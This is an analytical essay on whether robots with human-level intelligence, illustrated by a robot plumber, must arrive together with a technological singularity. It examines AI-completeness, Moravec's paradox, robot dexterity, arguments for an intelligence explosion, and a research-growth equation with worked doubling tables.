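# Would robots with human-level intelligence have to arrive together with a singularity?

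## What the claim says

Mobile human-level AI is a machine that can move around and do, without help, the range of physical and mental work an ordinary person can do. Nobody has built one. A technological singularity is a break in human history caused by technology, in most accounts by artificial intelligence that improves itself. Some people who write about AI hold that the two must arrive together, so a robot with a person's abilities could not start work in a world that otherwise carried on as before. Others think it could, and that the robot would be one more useful machine, like the car.

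A plumbing repair makes the dispute concrete. Suppose a brown stain is spreading across a ceiling, and the plumbing firm sends a robot, alone, to a house it has never seen. The robot has to find the way in, climb the stairs, and ask the owner whether the stain grows after someone takes a shower. Water runs along joists, so the robot has to work out the location of a hole that may be some distance from the stain. It must find the valve that shuts off the supply, which in an old house may be behind a kitchen cupboard or under layers of paint. It has to lift the floor without cutting a cable, work out what an earlier plumber did to the pipe, and turn a corroded nut hard enough to move it without snapping the fitting. If the part it brought doesn't fit, it needs another plan. Then it has to turn the water back on, wait to see whether the leak has stopped, and explain to the owner what it did.

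Work like this is an unpredictable physical task, meaning that nobody knows its setting, objects and problems in advance. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, writes that repair is very awkward for machines because breakdowns are non-routine by nature, whatever is already around the fault constrains the work, and the job often requires dexterity in cramped places.

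Each of the robot's steps is unremarkable by itself, but a machine that can manage all of them in any house can see, plan, talk, learn on the spot and recover from its own mistakes. It is hard to name a desk job that such a machine couldn't do. Engineers could copy its software into a data centre and set it to AI research, or leave the software in the robot and put the robot to work in a robot factory. People who think a robot plumber could not exist in an otherwise ordinary world usually have one or both of these uses in mind.

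### Machines that resemble the robot plumber

A general-purpose robot is intended for many different tasks instead of one. A machine that folds laundry, stacks boxes and wipes tables qualifies, even if it doesn't have a human shape and its intelligence is far below human level. So the sale of such robots would not settle whether robots with human-level intelligence have to arrive together with a singularity.

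Many newer robots run on a robot foundation model, a large neural network that learns from images, language and recorded movements, and turns camera images and instructions into motion. Much of the training data comes from people. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* describes the usual method, in which operators steer a robot through a task many times and engineers then train a model to imitate them.

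That steering is teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) notes that operators have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s. They have since used teleoperation for surgery and underwater construction. If a teleoperated robot mended the leak, that would show that its body was good enough for plumbing, but it would show nothing about machine intelligence, because the operator would have supplied the intelligence.

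Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the mental work people do, at a competitive cost, with or without a body. Binder's practical test is whether you could give it a task as you would to a skilled employee and expect competent work. According to Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, some people consider a body a prerequisite for AGI. Binder argues instead that an AI able to do every remote job could learn to run a robot, because those jobs together already require real-time control, spatial reasoning and continual learning.

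### The argument in four premises

Different writers defend different parts of the claim. Put together, the parts make this argument:

1. Unpredictable physical tasks take general human-level intelligence.
2. Machines with such intelligence set off an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that machine ability rises quickly and far beyond the human level.
3. Separately, machines that can do all physical work can build more of themselves, and so set off explosive growth: an economy that grows about ten or more times faster than today's.
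4. Either process breaks the continuity of human civilisation.

If all four are true, mobile human-level AI cannot exist for long in an otherwise ordinary world. Two arguments lead to that conclusion, one about intelligence (premises 1, 2 and 4) and one about production (premises 3 and 4). A critic who refutes only the intelligence explosion therefore leaves the production argument intact. That argument doesn't depend on how intelligent the robots are, provided they can do the work.

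The Next Web, a technology news site, gave a popular version of premise 1 in 2022, writing that a modern robot could change the exact same light bulb a million times, but that changing one in any random home would require AGI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made a similar assumption about a more demanding job, caring for an elderly person at home. He imagines the robot as an AGI agent that must adapt to the details of a particular house and to a person who keeps ageing. Premise 1 amounts to the claim that plumbing is AI-complete, which is computer scientists' term for a problem that only a machine with general human-level intelligence could solve.

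Premise 2 combines two claims. The classic argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a machine much cleverer than any human, whereas the robot plumber only has to match an ordinary one. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010), which distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and from AI++, which exceeds that human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Premise 2 requires both that AI leads to AI+ and that AI+ leads to AI++. Chalmers says each step would follow "soon after, absent defeaters", where a defeater is a disaster, a lack of inclination or deliberate prevention.

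The best evidence that premise 3 holds independently is how Binder sets up the problem. He assumes no new technology and no self-improvement to superintelligence, and still arrives at explosive growth, because robots would let factories manufacture workers, the one input they have never been able to make. This loop, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, is called an industrial explosion. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought, goes further and discusses why the case for self-reinforcing improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software.

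That leaves premise 4, which is partly a judgement about what counts as a "break". *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, defines growth as explosive when world output in a year exceeds 130 per cent of its highest earlier level. At that rate output doubles in about two years and eight months, which could be called a rupture or an enormous boom. Binder calls it a rupture on political grounds, because states have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and a fully automated state would need them as neither. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter is more guarded about the intelligence route. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he allows that engineering difficulties might stop the process early, in which case it might look more like the earlier jumps in growth that came with farming and industry than like a singularity.

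### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered this subject through Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in the form we know. The remark is about acceleration and does not mention thinking machines. Of the later versions of the idea that can be measured, explosive growth is the closest to it.

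Seven years later, the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism that most people now associate with the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chalmers). Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

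For Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, the singularity was mainly a loss of predictability. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, describes it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In a 1983 essay, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he compared it to the impenetrable centre of a black hole.

"Singularity" also has a strict mathematical sense, in which some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably rule that out, and the argument about robots does not depend on this sense.

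The claim depends on what "singularity" means. If it means an intelligence explosion, the claim is that nobody will have robot plumbers without also having machine minds far beyond our own, however many robots there are. If it means explosive growth, the number of robots matters a great deal. One brilliant prototype would not move any economic statistic, while millions of less intelligent machines might, if together they could do all the work of making more. If it means a loss of predictability, it is hard to see how anyone would test the claim, since there is no agreed measure of how predictable the world is.

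The same future can also count as a singularity under one meaning but not another. If robots of merely human ability multiplied until the economy doubled every year, and no machine ever became smarter than people, that future would easily fit von Neumann's remark. Vinge would not call it a singularity, because he considers superhuman intelligence essential and thinks that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

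Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, complained about people who blend the meanings of "singularity". He observed that the strong version of the acceleration view treats technological change as a smooth curve from which one can read off dates. On the strong version of Vinge's view, nobody can predict anything beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human minds. Someone who uses the curve to predict robot plumbers ten years after that arrival cannot also hold Vinge's view.

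Using "singularity" loosely causes another problem. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the singularity had come, although people still did plumbing work. In his sense of the word, the singularity arrived before there were any robots with human-level intelligence.

### What "inseparable" could mean

The claim could mean that robots cause the singularity, either by building more robots or by doing the research that produces better minds. It could also mean only that the two arrive at about the same time, perhaps because AGI produces both. The intelligence route supports only the second reading. If plumbing takes general intelligence, and general intelligence sets off an explosion, then the explosion can start in a data centre and doesn't need robot bodies. The robots themselves play a causal role only in the production route.

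"About the same time" needs a limit, or no evidence could count against the claim. Chalmers takes "soon after" to mean within decades, which is deliberately cautious for his purposes but very generous here. The claim would still hold if families had robot plumbers for a generation, in an otherwise ordinary world, before a singularity. Ten years is a more useful limit, and it is also the most that Transpolitica allows for the whole upheaval. Below, "explosion" means either an intelligence explosion or explosive growth. With the ten-year limit, the possible orders of arrival bear on the two readings as follows.

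| Order of arrival | The robots cause the break | The two arrive at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots first, by more than ten years | Fails if the later break has another origin | Fails |
| Explosion first, by more than ten years | Fails | Fails |
| Together, within ten years | Undecided | Holds |
| Only one of them ever comes | Fails | Fails |

The entry is undecided because the robots and the explosion could have a common cause. More precise dates could still settle it, since the first capable robot could not have caused an explosion that began even one year earlier. Explosive growth could also start before capable robots exist. Davidson and MacAskill describe an industrial explosion in phases, and in the first phase AI directs human labour.

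Several well-known writers lean towards the explosion coming first. Yudkowsky comes closest to stating the whole claim in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013). He argued that automating most human labour should take advanced general AI, and that businesses adopt new technology slowly, while an AI rewriting its own code would not have to wait for them. He therefore guessed that an intelligence explosion would happen before moderately advanced machines could crowd people out of the economy. He contrasted this with a picture he credited to the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines gradually pass the equivalent of IQ 70, 80 and 90 and take over more jobs at each stage. Yudkowsky's prediction concerns the whole labour market, however, so it is compatible with a few robots working as plumbers shortly before the explosion.

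Holden Karnofsky, who writes on the long-run effects of AI, reaches a similar view in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI* by comparing what the jobs require. To make low-skilled workers unemployable, machines would have to do everything that perhaps a tenth of people can do, which could take human-level language, logic, fine motor control and social skill. AI might do the work of scientists and engineers without some of the motor and social skills. Karnofsky sees "a solid chance" that AI will be able to do scientists' work before it can do everything low-skilled workers can.

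Vinge also considered a future with no singularity, in which hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the complexity of designing it. People are left with very powerful machines, but nothing in them ever "wakes up". Whether that world has robot plumbers depends on premise 1. If unpredictable physical work requires general intelligence, that world has neither robot plumbers nor an intelligence explosion. If the work requires something less, robot plumbers arrive without an explosion, which would refute both readings of the claim.

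Many believers may care about a weaker claim than either reading: that nobody will ever see a robot plumber in an ordinary world. This claim would hold if an explosion came first, whether robots followed soon after, much later or never. It would be refuted only if robots worked for years while the world remained ordinary.

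## Conceptual arguments: does unpredictable physical work take general intelligence?

Premise 1 amounts to the claim that unpredictable physical work is AI-complete. The term dates from the 1980s and is modeled on "NP-complete", which describes a family of mathematical problems so closely related that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from the 1990s, Shapiro calls a research area AI-complete if solving its central problem would amount to building a generally intelligent program. Shapiro includes robotics because an intelligent robot has to adjust to new circumstances, which requires solving problems and learning. Learning is itself AI-complete, Shapiro argues, because "the ultimate learning machine" would acquire general intelligence. Šekrst, in *AI-Completeness* (2020), similarly counts dealing with unexpected circumstances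 as an AI-complete problem.

The argument has a gap at its last step. A robot in an unfamiliar house does need to learn some things, such as where the stopcock is and which floorboards are loose, but that doesn't mean it needs the ultimate learning machine's ability to learn anything. A rat learns its way around a new cellar but never learns arithmetic, so a job can require some learning without requiring general intelligence.

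Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), offers a stricter definition based on a "human oracle", a function that takes any problem written as text and returns whatever answer people could give. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a reasonably fast procedure can convert every other problem the oracle can solve into an instance of it. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, qualifies because the judge may ask anything. Chess doesn't, because a chess position holds too little information to encode, for example, a question about foreign policy.

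Under this definition, a plumbing robot faces an AI-complete problem if it must talk as freely as a human plumber, because the owner of the house might ask it anything while it works. Without the conversation, plumbing looks more like chess, since it is hard to see how a leaking pipe could encode an arbitrary question. The definition also leaves out manual skill, because the oracle handles only text.

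### The coffee test

A popular test of the same idea uses an easier job than plumbing. In 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not seen before. AI researchers turned the prediction into an exam, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists among four possible tests for AGI. The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an account of a workshop at the University of Tennessee, gives a fuller version. The robot has to knock on the front door, explain itself to a householder who knows nothing about robots, find the kitchen and the coffee, make the drink to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

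The coffee test is hard, according to the Foresight Institute, because the robot has to find its problems as well as solve them. Engineers could hand-code most of the skills, but it would be much cheaper to build a coffee maker into the robot. The only economical way to pass is therefore to build a machine that can learn household chores in general. Dexterity is only part of the difficulty. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee* (2025), a person physically carried out the directions of an AI model that is now old, and the model still made three mistakes that it could not recover from without human help.

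The account also includes a guess that a ten-year-old could pass in the vast majority of homes after about a week of practice. Either side could cite this guess. A ten-year-old has general intelligence if anyone does, and may grow up to learn plumbing or physics. But ten-year-olds don't do AI research, and the test requires no ability that they lack.

### The reasoning in a repair

The case for premise 1 is stronger for repair than for coffee, because repair can require the robot to form and test its own hypotheses. The stain on the ceiling is an example. A supply pipe is under pressure all day, so a hole in it drips all day, whereas a waste pipe leaks only while water runs through it. If the stain grows after showers, the main supply pipe is probably not the source. That leaves the waste pipe, the short pipe up to the shower head, and the seal around the tray. The robot can tell these apart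 with small experiments. It pours a bucket of water straight down the drain and looks for drips below. If the ceiling stays dry, it runs the shower with the head held over the drain, so that no water touches the walls. If there is still no drip, it wets the walls and the seal.

The robot needs language before it runs the experiment. The owner may not mention showers. She may say only that the stain is worse at weekends, and the robot has to think to ask who is in the house then. It also has to plan the repair. Cutting the ceiling from below is quicker than lifting the bathroom floor, but it leaves a hole to plaster, and the owner may care more about the ceiling than about the time. The robot should test the stopcock before it loosens anything, and check that it can get a spare part so that it doesn't leave a family without water overnight. It has to improvise if the pipe turns out to be an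 old imperial size that modern fittings don't quite fit.

A programmer couldn't write down beforehand every condition a physical job depends on, because the list would never end. The computer scientist John McCarthy illustrated the problem with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, you need oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and someone can always think of another condition. People manage because they notice when something is wrong and work out what to do about it. A robot plumber would seem to need the same general ability.

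Claims that a task requires general intelligence have often been wrong, though. MIRI recalls that in 1976 Good, who had described the intelligence explosion eleven years earlier, wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Chess programs later beat every human champion but could do nothing else. MIRI adds that a researcher in the 1960s might well have taken a driverless car as a sign of AGI, not foreseeing that Google's engineers would map almost every road in advance.

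Plumbing may have its own shortcuts, even though nobody can map the space under every bathroom floor. A firm could send a robot that fixes the most common faults and calls a person for the rest, or one that replaces a whole run of pipe without diagnosing the fault. Binder notes that technicians in aviation and data centres already swap out faulty modules and fix them on a bench. Premise 1 is much more plausible if a robot has to finish every job than if it has to finish only most of them.

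### Hard for machines, easy for animals

A job can be difficult for machines without requiring general intelligence. This matters because part of the appeal of premise 1 is that this sort of work has been so difficult for robots. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

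Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, and the older a skill is, the more time selection has had to refine it. Old skills run mostly outside consciousness, so they feel effortless and people underrate how difficult they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because we are bad at it, but it may be fairly easy for engineers to copy.

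If Moravec was right, robots fail at plumbing mainly because they see and handle things badly, and they could improve at both without improving at science. The part of the repair that seems to take intelligence may be the easy part, since a chatbot can already suggest pouring a bucket of water down the drain. Binder's description of AI in 2026 also fits this pattern, with AI systems beginning to produce original proofs on long-open problems in mathematics while robots fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

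The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. In his view, it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and can't predict which ones will be hard. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes the more modest claim that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. If even the modest claim is right, the long failure of robots at household repair is poor evidence that repair needs general intelligence.

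Brooks went further than Moravec, arguing from the mid-1980s that AI researchers had mistaken the things educated people find challenging, such as chess and calculus, for intelligence itself, and had overlooked what any four-year-old does without effort. He set out to build robots that had sensing and action but no reasoning in between. His companies' products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which can work in rooms its makers have never seen because it needs to know so little about them.

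A robot can vacuum adequately despite mistakes, however, and Brooks no longer relies on sensing and action alone. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he suggests that people handling objects sometimes follow a plan made up of subtasks, and that touch probably adjusts their movements as they go. A robot would have to learn the planning as well as the reflexes. That falls far short of abstract reasoning, but it is more than his early robots had.

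Animals are better evidence than vacuum cleaners, because some cope with unfamiliar places and materials without doing science. Rats move into ships, sewers and warehouses unlike anything their ancestors lived in. Young chimpanzees spend years learning to crack nuts with stones. In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists later found that wild crows of the same species bend twigs for their tools, so Betty may have been less inventive than she seemed, but wire was still an unfamiliar material.

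Animals show that coping with unfamiliar settings and objects doesn't take human-level intelligence, but they are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems, which call for diagnosis and improvisation. No animal repairs pipes. An animal picks its own goals and can walk away from a problem that doesn't suit it, whereas a plumber has to fix a particular leak, to someone else's satisfaction, in a hidden system that other people designed.

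In a post for the Foresight Institute, J. Storrs Hall places a stage of machine intelligence between animals and scientists. He gives the stages mock species names. *Robo insectis* has fixed, hand-coded skills, and his examples include the Roomba. *Robo habilis* has the intelligence of a robot housemaid and can handle service jobs in the real world. *Robo sapiens* can do anything a person can, including AI research. Hall expects going from *habilis* to *sapiens* to take "at least a decade, maybe two". If he is right, household robots could be at work for ten years or more before any machine could automate AI research.

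The estimate is only Hall's guess, and the same post gives a reason to doubt the order. Computer chips were getting cheaper much faster than robot bodies, so Hall also imagined a period in which desktop computers replaced office workers while human manual workers still cost less than a capable humanoid. An AI with a housemaid's level of intelligence might exist for years before anyone could afford to give it a body.

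### Could a robot plumber learn to do research?

Human plumbers seem to refute any strong version of premise 1, since millions of them can mend any leak but can't improve an AI system. Most skilled manual workers could not do AI research, and neither could most lawyers or novelists. Some could learn to with years of study, but not all.

Believers in premise 1 can reply that a robot plumber could learn other trades too, because software isn't limited to one body and one working life as a human plumber is. MIRI argues that no single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs, though many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them after a lifetime of training. A machine with the same general intelligence, a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably do so much sooner. Once one copy had learned accountancy, its owners could give the skill to every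 other copy.

A thousand copies of a robot plumber can mend a thousand leaks, but none of them is better at mathematics than the original. Running the software faster helps if the plumber lacked the time for research, but does much less if it lacked the ability. Copies of one machine also lack the variation found among a million human plumbers, some of whom would have made excellent scientists with a different start in life. Engineers could, however, train the copies differently and keep the best.

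The part about learning other trades is the strongest, and it depends on how the machine acquired its skill. A person learns plumbing with an ability that would have worked just as well for carpentry or nursing. A robot might learn it from an enormous number of recorded repairs, and then it would have a plumber's skill without a plumber's ability to learn. Today's robots are closer to the second case. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* (2026) reports that humanoids made by the robotics company Figure completed 56 per cent of trials on three chores in 30 homes they had never seen. But the robots had already trained on those chores elsewhere, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026).

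An ordinary person's range of work includes learning new work, so mobile human-level AI must be able to do that too. The reply therefore works against anyone who thinks such a machine would remain a plumber, but not against someone who expects robots that can fix leaks and learn little else. Even where it works, it shows only that the machine could learn what ordinary people can learn. Whether many fast copies of that machine could do useful AI research is a question for premise 2.

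### Does general intelligence bring physical skill with it?

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky lean towards expecting an intelligence explosion before robot plumbers. If so, Binder thinks robot plumbers could follow quickly, because he expects AGI to learn to run robots. He compares AGI to a person operating an unfamiliar machine, who becomes passable within hours and proficient within months.

The history of teleoperation partly supports Binder. People have long done skilled work through machines with far cruder hands than their own, so those machines often lacked only a controller. Binder also cites amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. He argues that if a human mind can do that much with a hook, a machine with as good a mind and more patience could do a lot with a simple gripper. Researchers at Stanford and Caltech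 have tried something similar on a small scale. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* (2026) reports that they let GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI promotes mainly for operating computers, direct a humanoid around a kitchen it had never seen. The model chose what to do and where, but it relied on five ready-made skills such as grasping and opening a drawer.

Brooks believes that hands are a much bigger obstacle. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip, and Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on them. Robotics companies hope to train dexterity with a large network and a great deal of data, as others did for speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks replies that those successes depended on generations of work on recording and transmitting sound, pictures and text, from which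 engineers had already learned which parts of the signal matter to people. There is no comparable tradition of recording touch. Tesla and Figure train largely on video of people's hands, which doesn't record the forces involved.

Some groups do collect touch data. Brooks describes an MIT group that attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, so that the wearer's movements and the robot's contact with objects are recorded together. *The age of household robots might finally be here* (Jacobs, 2025) describes a start-up, Sunday Robotics, that pays people to do chores in $400 gloves that measure grip strength and finger position. Neither method captures nearly as much as the 17,000 receptors in a human hand. Brooks also has a stake in the argument, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes for money with the makers of humanoids.

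Binder and Brooks both cite people with numb fingertips. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she drops a match, fails to pick it up, and takes four times as long. Binder points out that people in this condition grip too hard and bungle fast movements but can still lift a brimming glass without spilling it. Both descriptions are fair. Taking four times as long would ruin a human tradesman, but it might not matter much for a cheap robot that works through the night, except in an emergency such as a serious leak.

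Strength is a separate problem. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* reports that one well-known robot hand can carry 9 kilograms and another 4, while an average man can lift 20 or more in each hand. Better artificial muscles and skins need new materials, which researchers have to make and wear out in real tests, so a very clever AI could shorten the work but not do it all by simulation. A reader of the article objected that people learn to operate almost any remote-controlled robot in hours, so AI that had been through an intelligence explosion should manage at least as well with existing machines. That is a good answer for jobs that existing machines can physically do, but those may not include loosening a corroded nut behind a bath.

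Binder replies that most physical production doesn't need good hands. He went through the tasks in the industries an economy would need to keep building robots, and weighted each task by the number of people who do it. More than half of the work would be unnecessary in an automated economy or could be done by a remote worker. Another 6 per cent was driving vehicles and operating machines such as cranes, and 8 per cent was inspecting things and reading instruments. Only a third required a body that moves and handles objects.

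About half of that manual work happens in factories, where engineers can fix a tool straight onto a robot arm and lay out the room to suit it. Roughly another third is outdoor work, which is messier but mostly coarse and heavy, and people already do much of it with machines. Maintenance and repair make up the remaining 18 per cent. Designers can make new equipment easier for robots to work on, with parts that slide into place on pins and cable runs that a machine can reach, but old equipment lacks these features. Binder is least sure about work that someone has to do by feel in a cramped space, out of view of any camera. He guesses that if industry had to automate everything today, it would fail at a few per cent of the tasks.

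Plumbing in an old house is close to the worst case for Binder's argument and the best case for Brooks's. They disagree less than they seem to, because Brooks says today's methods won't give robots human dexterity, and Binder says robots can do most industrial work without it. If both are right, general intelligence would be enough for most physical production but not, by itself, for plumbing, and AGI could run factories full of robots for some years while people still fixed the pipes in old houses.

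### Which humans does "human-level" refer to?

Much of the dispute about premise 1 comes from the phrase "human-level". *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) defines its goal as a machine that interacts as people do and performs open-ended real-world tasks with "human-level proficiency". It sets out five levels modelled on those for driverless cars. The third covers limited types of task, and the fifth covers open tasks and includes safe operation. A robot that could mend common leaks and do little else would belong around the third level. But the definition does not specify which human a fifth-level machine has to match.

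General intelligence might mean the abilities of an average worker. Yampolskiy's version of the human oracle for this, HumanAverage, returns the average of everyone's answers, but a better standard for a robot is a working person who knows one trade and could learn others at an ordinary pace. In this sense, Premise 1 is close to true if the robot has to take whatever job comes. Finding an unknown fault in an unfamiliar house, agreeing with a stranger on what to do, and carrying on when the plan fails will use most of an ordinary person's abilities. Someone may still find a way to do this work without general intelligence, as people did for chess, and a robot that can refuse the awkward jobs needs much less of it.

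Another standard is the best worker in each field. Yampolskiy's main oracle, HumanBest, combines all human minds and has every mental ability that any person has. Premise 1 is false by this standard, because plumbers can fix leaks without also being leading surgeons and mathematicians.

The third standard is the ability to do the work of the whole workforce. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test", which MIRI favours as a working definition of AGI. Machines pass if they could completely automate the economically important jobs. They would need only ordinary competence, but in all of those jobs. A robot could mend pipes without meeting this standard either. Even replacing every manual worker might not require any single machine to meet it, since robots could specialise, as human workers do.

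Premise 1 therefore holds only for the average worker's level of intelligence, and only for robots that have to deal with unpredictable conditions. An intelligence explosion needs machines that are good at AI research, which the average worker can't do. Defending Premise 2 therefore requires showing that machines with an average worker's intelligence would lead to machines that are good at AI research.

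## Theory of the intelligence explosion: does human-level AI set it off?

Good's argument starts from a machine that can design better machines than people can, which takes far more ability than a robot needs to work as a plumber. Chalmers spells out a step that Good left implicit. If people designed this machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each machine that follows. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He also thought that someone would probably build one in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

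Good's argument doesn't show that a machine that only equals its designers would set off an intelligence explosion. It could design whatever they can, including another machine like itself, but Good gives no reason why the next one should be better. A machine with an average worker's intelligence couldn't even design its equal, since the average worker could not have designed it.

Chalmers closes this gap with the idea of an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. If such a method produces human-level AI, people will soon be able to extend it, and the result will be AI+. Some methods are not extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction doesn't lead to more intelligent children. Copying a brain onto a computer has the same limit, since a perfect copy would be no more intelligent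 than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because engineers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

In this argument, people extend the method that produced the AI, so it doesn't matter that a robot plumber couldn't do AI research, provided the engineers who built it carry on working. But this also means that the robot itself contributes very little to reaching AI+, and its arrival would only be a sign that the engineers were close.

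The methods used to train today's robots may not extend to superhuman ability. Many robots learn by imitating people who operate them remotely, and a machine that only imitates has no clear way to become much better than its teachers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for superhuman systems. In mathematics and programming, developers avoid this problem by letting a model make its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. A computer can check a proof in seconds, whereas a robot that practises on pipes needs real pipes or a very good simulation of corrosion. This method may therefore produce superhuman reasoning long before it produces superhuman manual skill.

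In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) doubts the step even for the mind, arguing that Chalmers confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. People can learn a new skill fairly easily but find it very hard to become better learners in general. Walsh added that better speech recognition had not improved deep learning itself, and that every improvement had come from people's hard work. That example is now out of date, since AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. But the distinction still applies to the robot plumber, whose skill with pipes would not help it improve learning algorithms.

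### Why Yudkowsky put the explosion first

Yudkowsky's 2013 argument comes closest to the claim that robots with human-level intelligence would have to arrive together with a singularity. It depends on the premise that, past some threshold of intelligence, an AI can improve itself faster than businesses adopt new technology. In *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* he says this would "utterly derail" the scenario in which human programmers gradually improve AI past the equivalent of IQ 90, 100 and 110.

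Yudkowsky draws his evidence for the threshold from human evolution, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection produced the difference in a few million years without foresight. He compares how much selection acted on our ancestors' brains with the abilities that resulted. He infers that improvements to a mind did not become drastically harder to find on the way to the human level, so an AI that used its gains to improve its own design might advance a long way.

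The inference from evolution to AI is a stretch, because natural selection worked on neurons and AI researchers are working on something else, which may have its own pattern of easy and hard improvements. Walsh also objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. He sees it as part of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and asks whether a machine would have to overtake the average human or the cleverest who ever lived.

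A fair answer to Walsh is that human researchers currently improve AI, so a machine that matches them can join in. That makes their level special even if it isn't a natural threshold. But it is the level of a good AI researcher, well above the ordinary competence a robot plumber needs.

The comparison of speeds also works only if the explosion is quick. If self-improvement took twenty years to get going, companies would have plenty of time to build and sell robots.

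### The growth equation

An early calculation, which Chalmers quotes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, suggested that the explosion would be very quick. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AI systems running on those computers do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the series adds up to four years. The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, even after researchers have used up the easy improvements.

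Recent models drop that assumption. Most of them adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces growth:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, which can be measured by how much useful work a given set of computers can do with it. R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

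With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays constant as A rises, so the growth rate falls. Companies can maintain the growth rate only by hiring more researchers. Once AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ/β is greater than 1, each improvement speeds up the next. If it is less than 1, improvements continue but come more and more slowly.

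Suppose that the first doubling of A takes 12 months and that λ is 1. If β is 0.8, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each takes about 13 per cent less time than the last. If β is 1.25, each takes about 19 per cent longer than the last.

| | β = 0.8 (λ/β = 1.25) | β = 1.25 (λ/β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 14.3 months |
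| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 17 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 57 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 24.6 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better on this measure. That takes several years if β is 0.8 and a generation if β is 1.25. In the slower case, households could use robot plumbers for much of that time without seeing anything they would call an explosion. The 1996 calculation is the special case in which β is zero.

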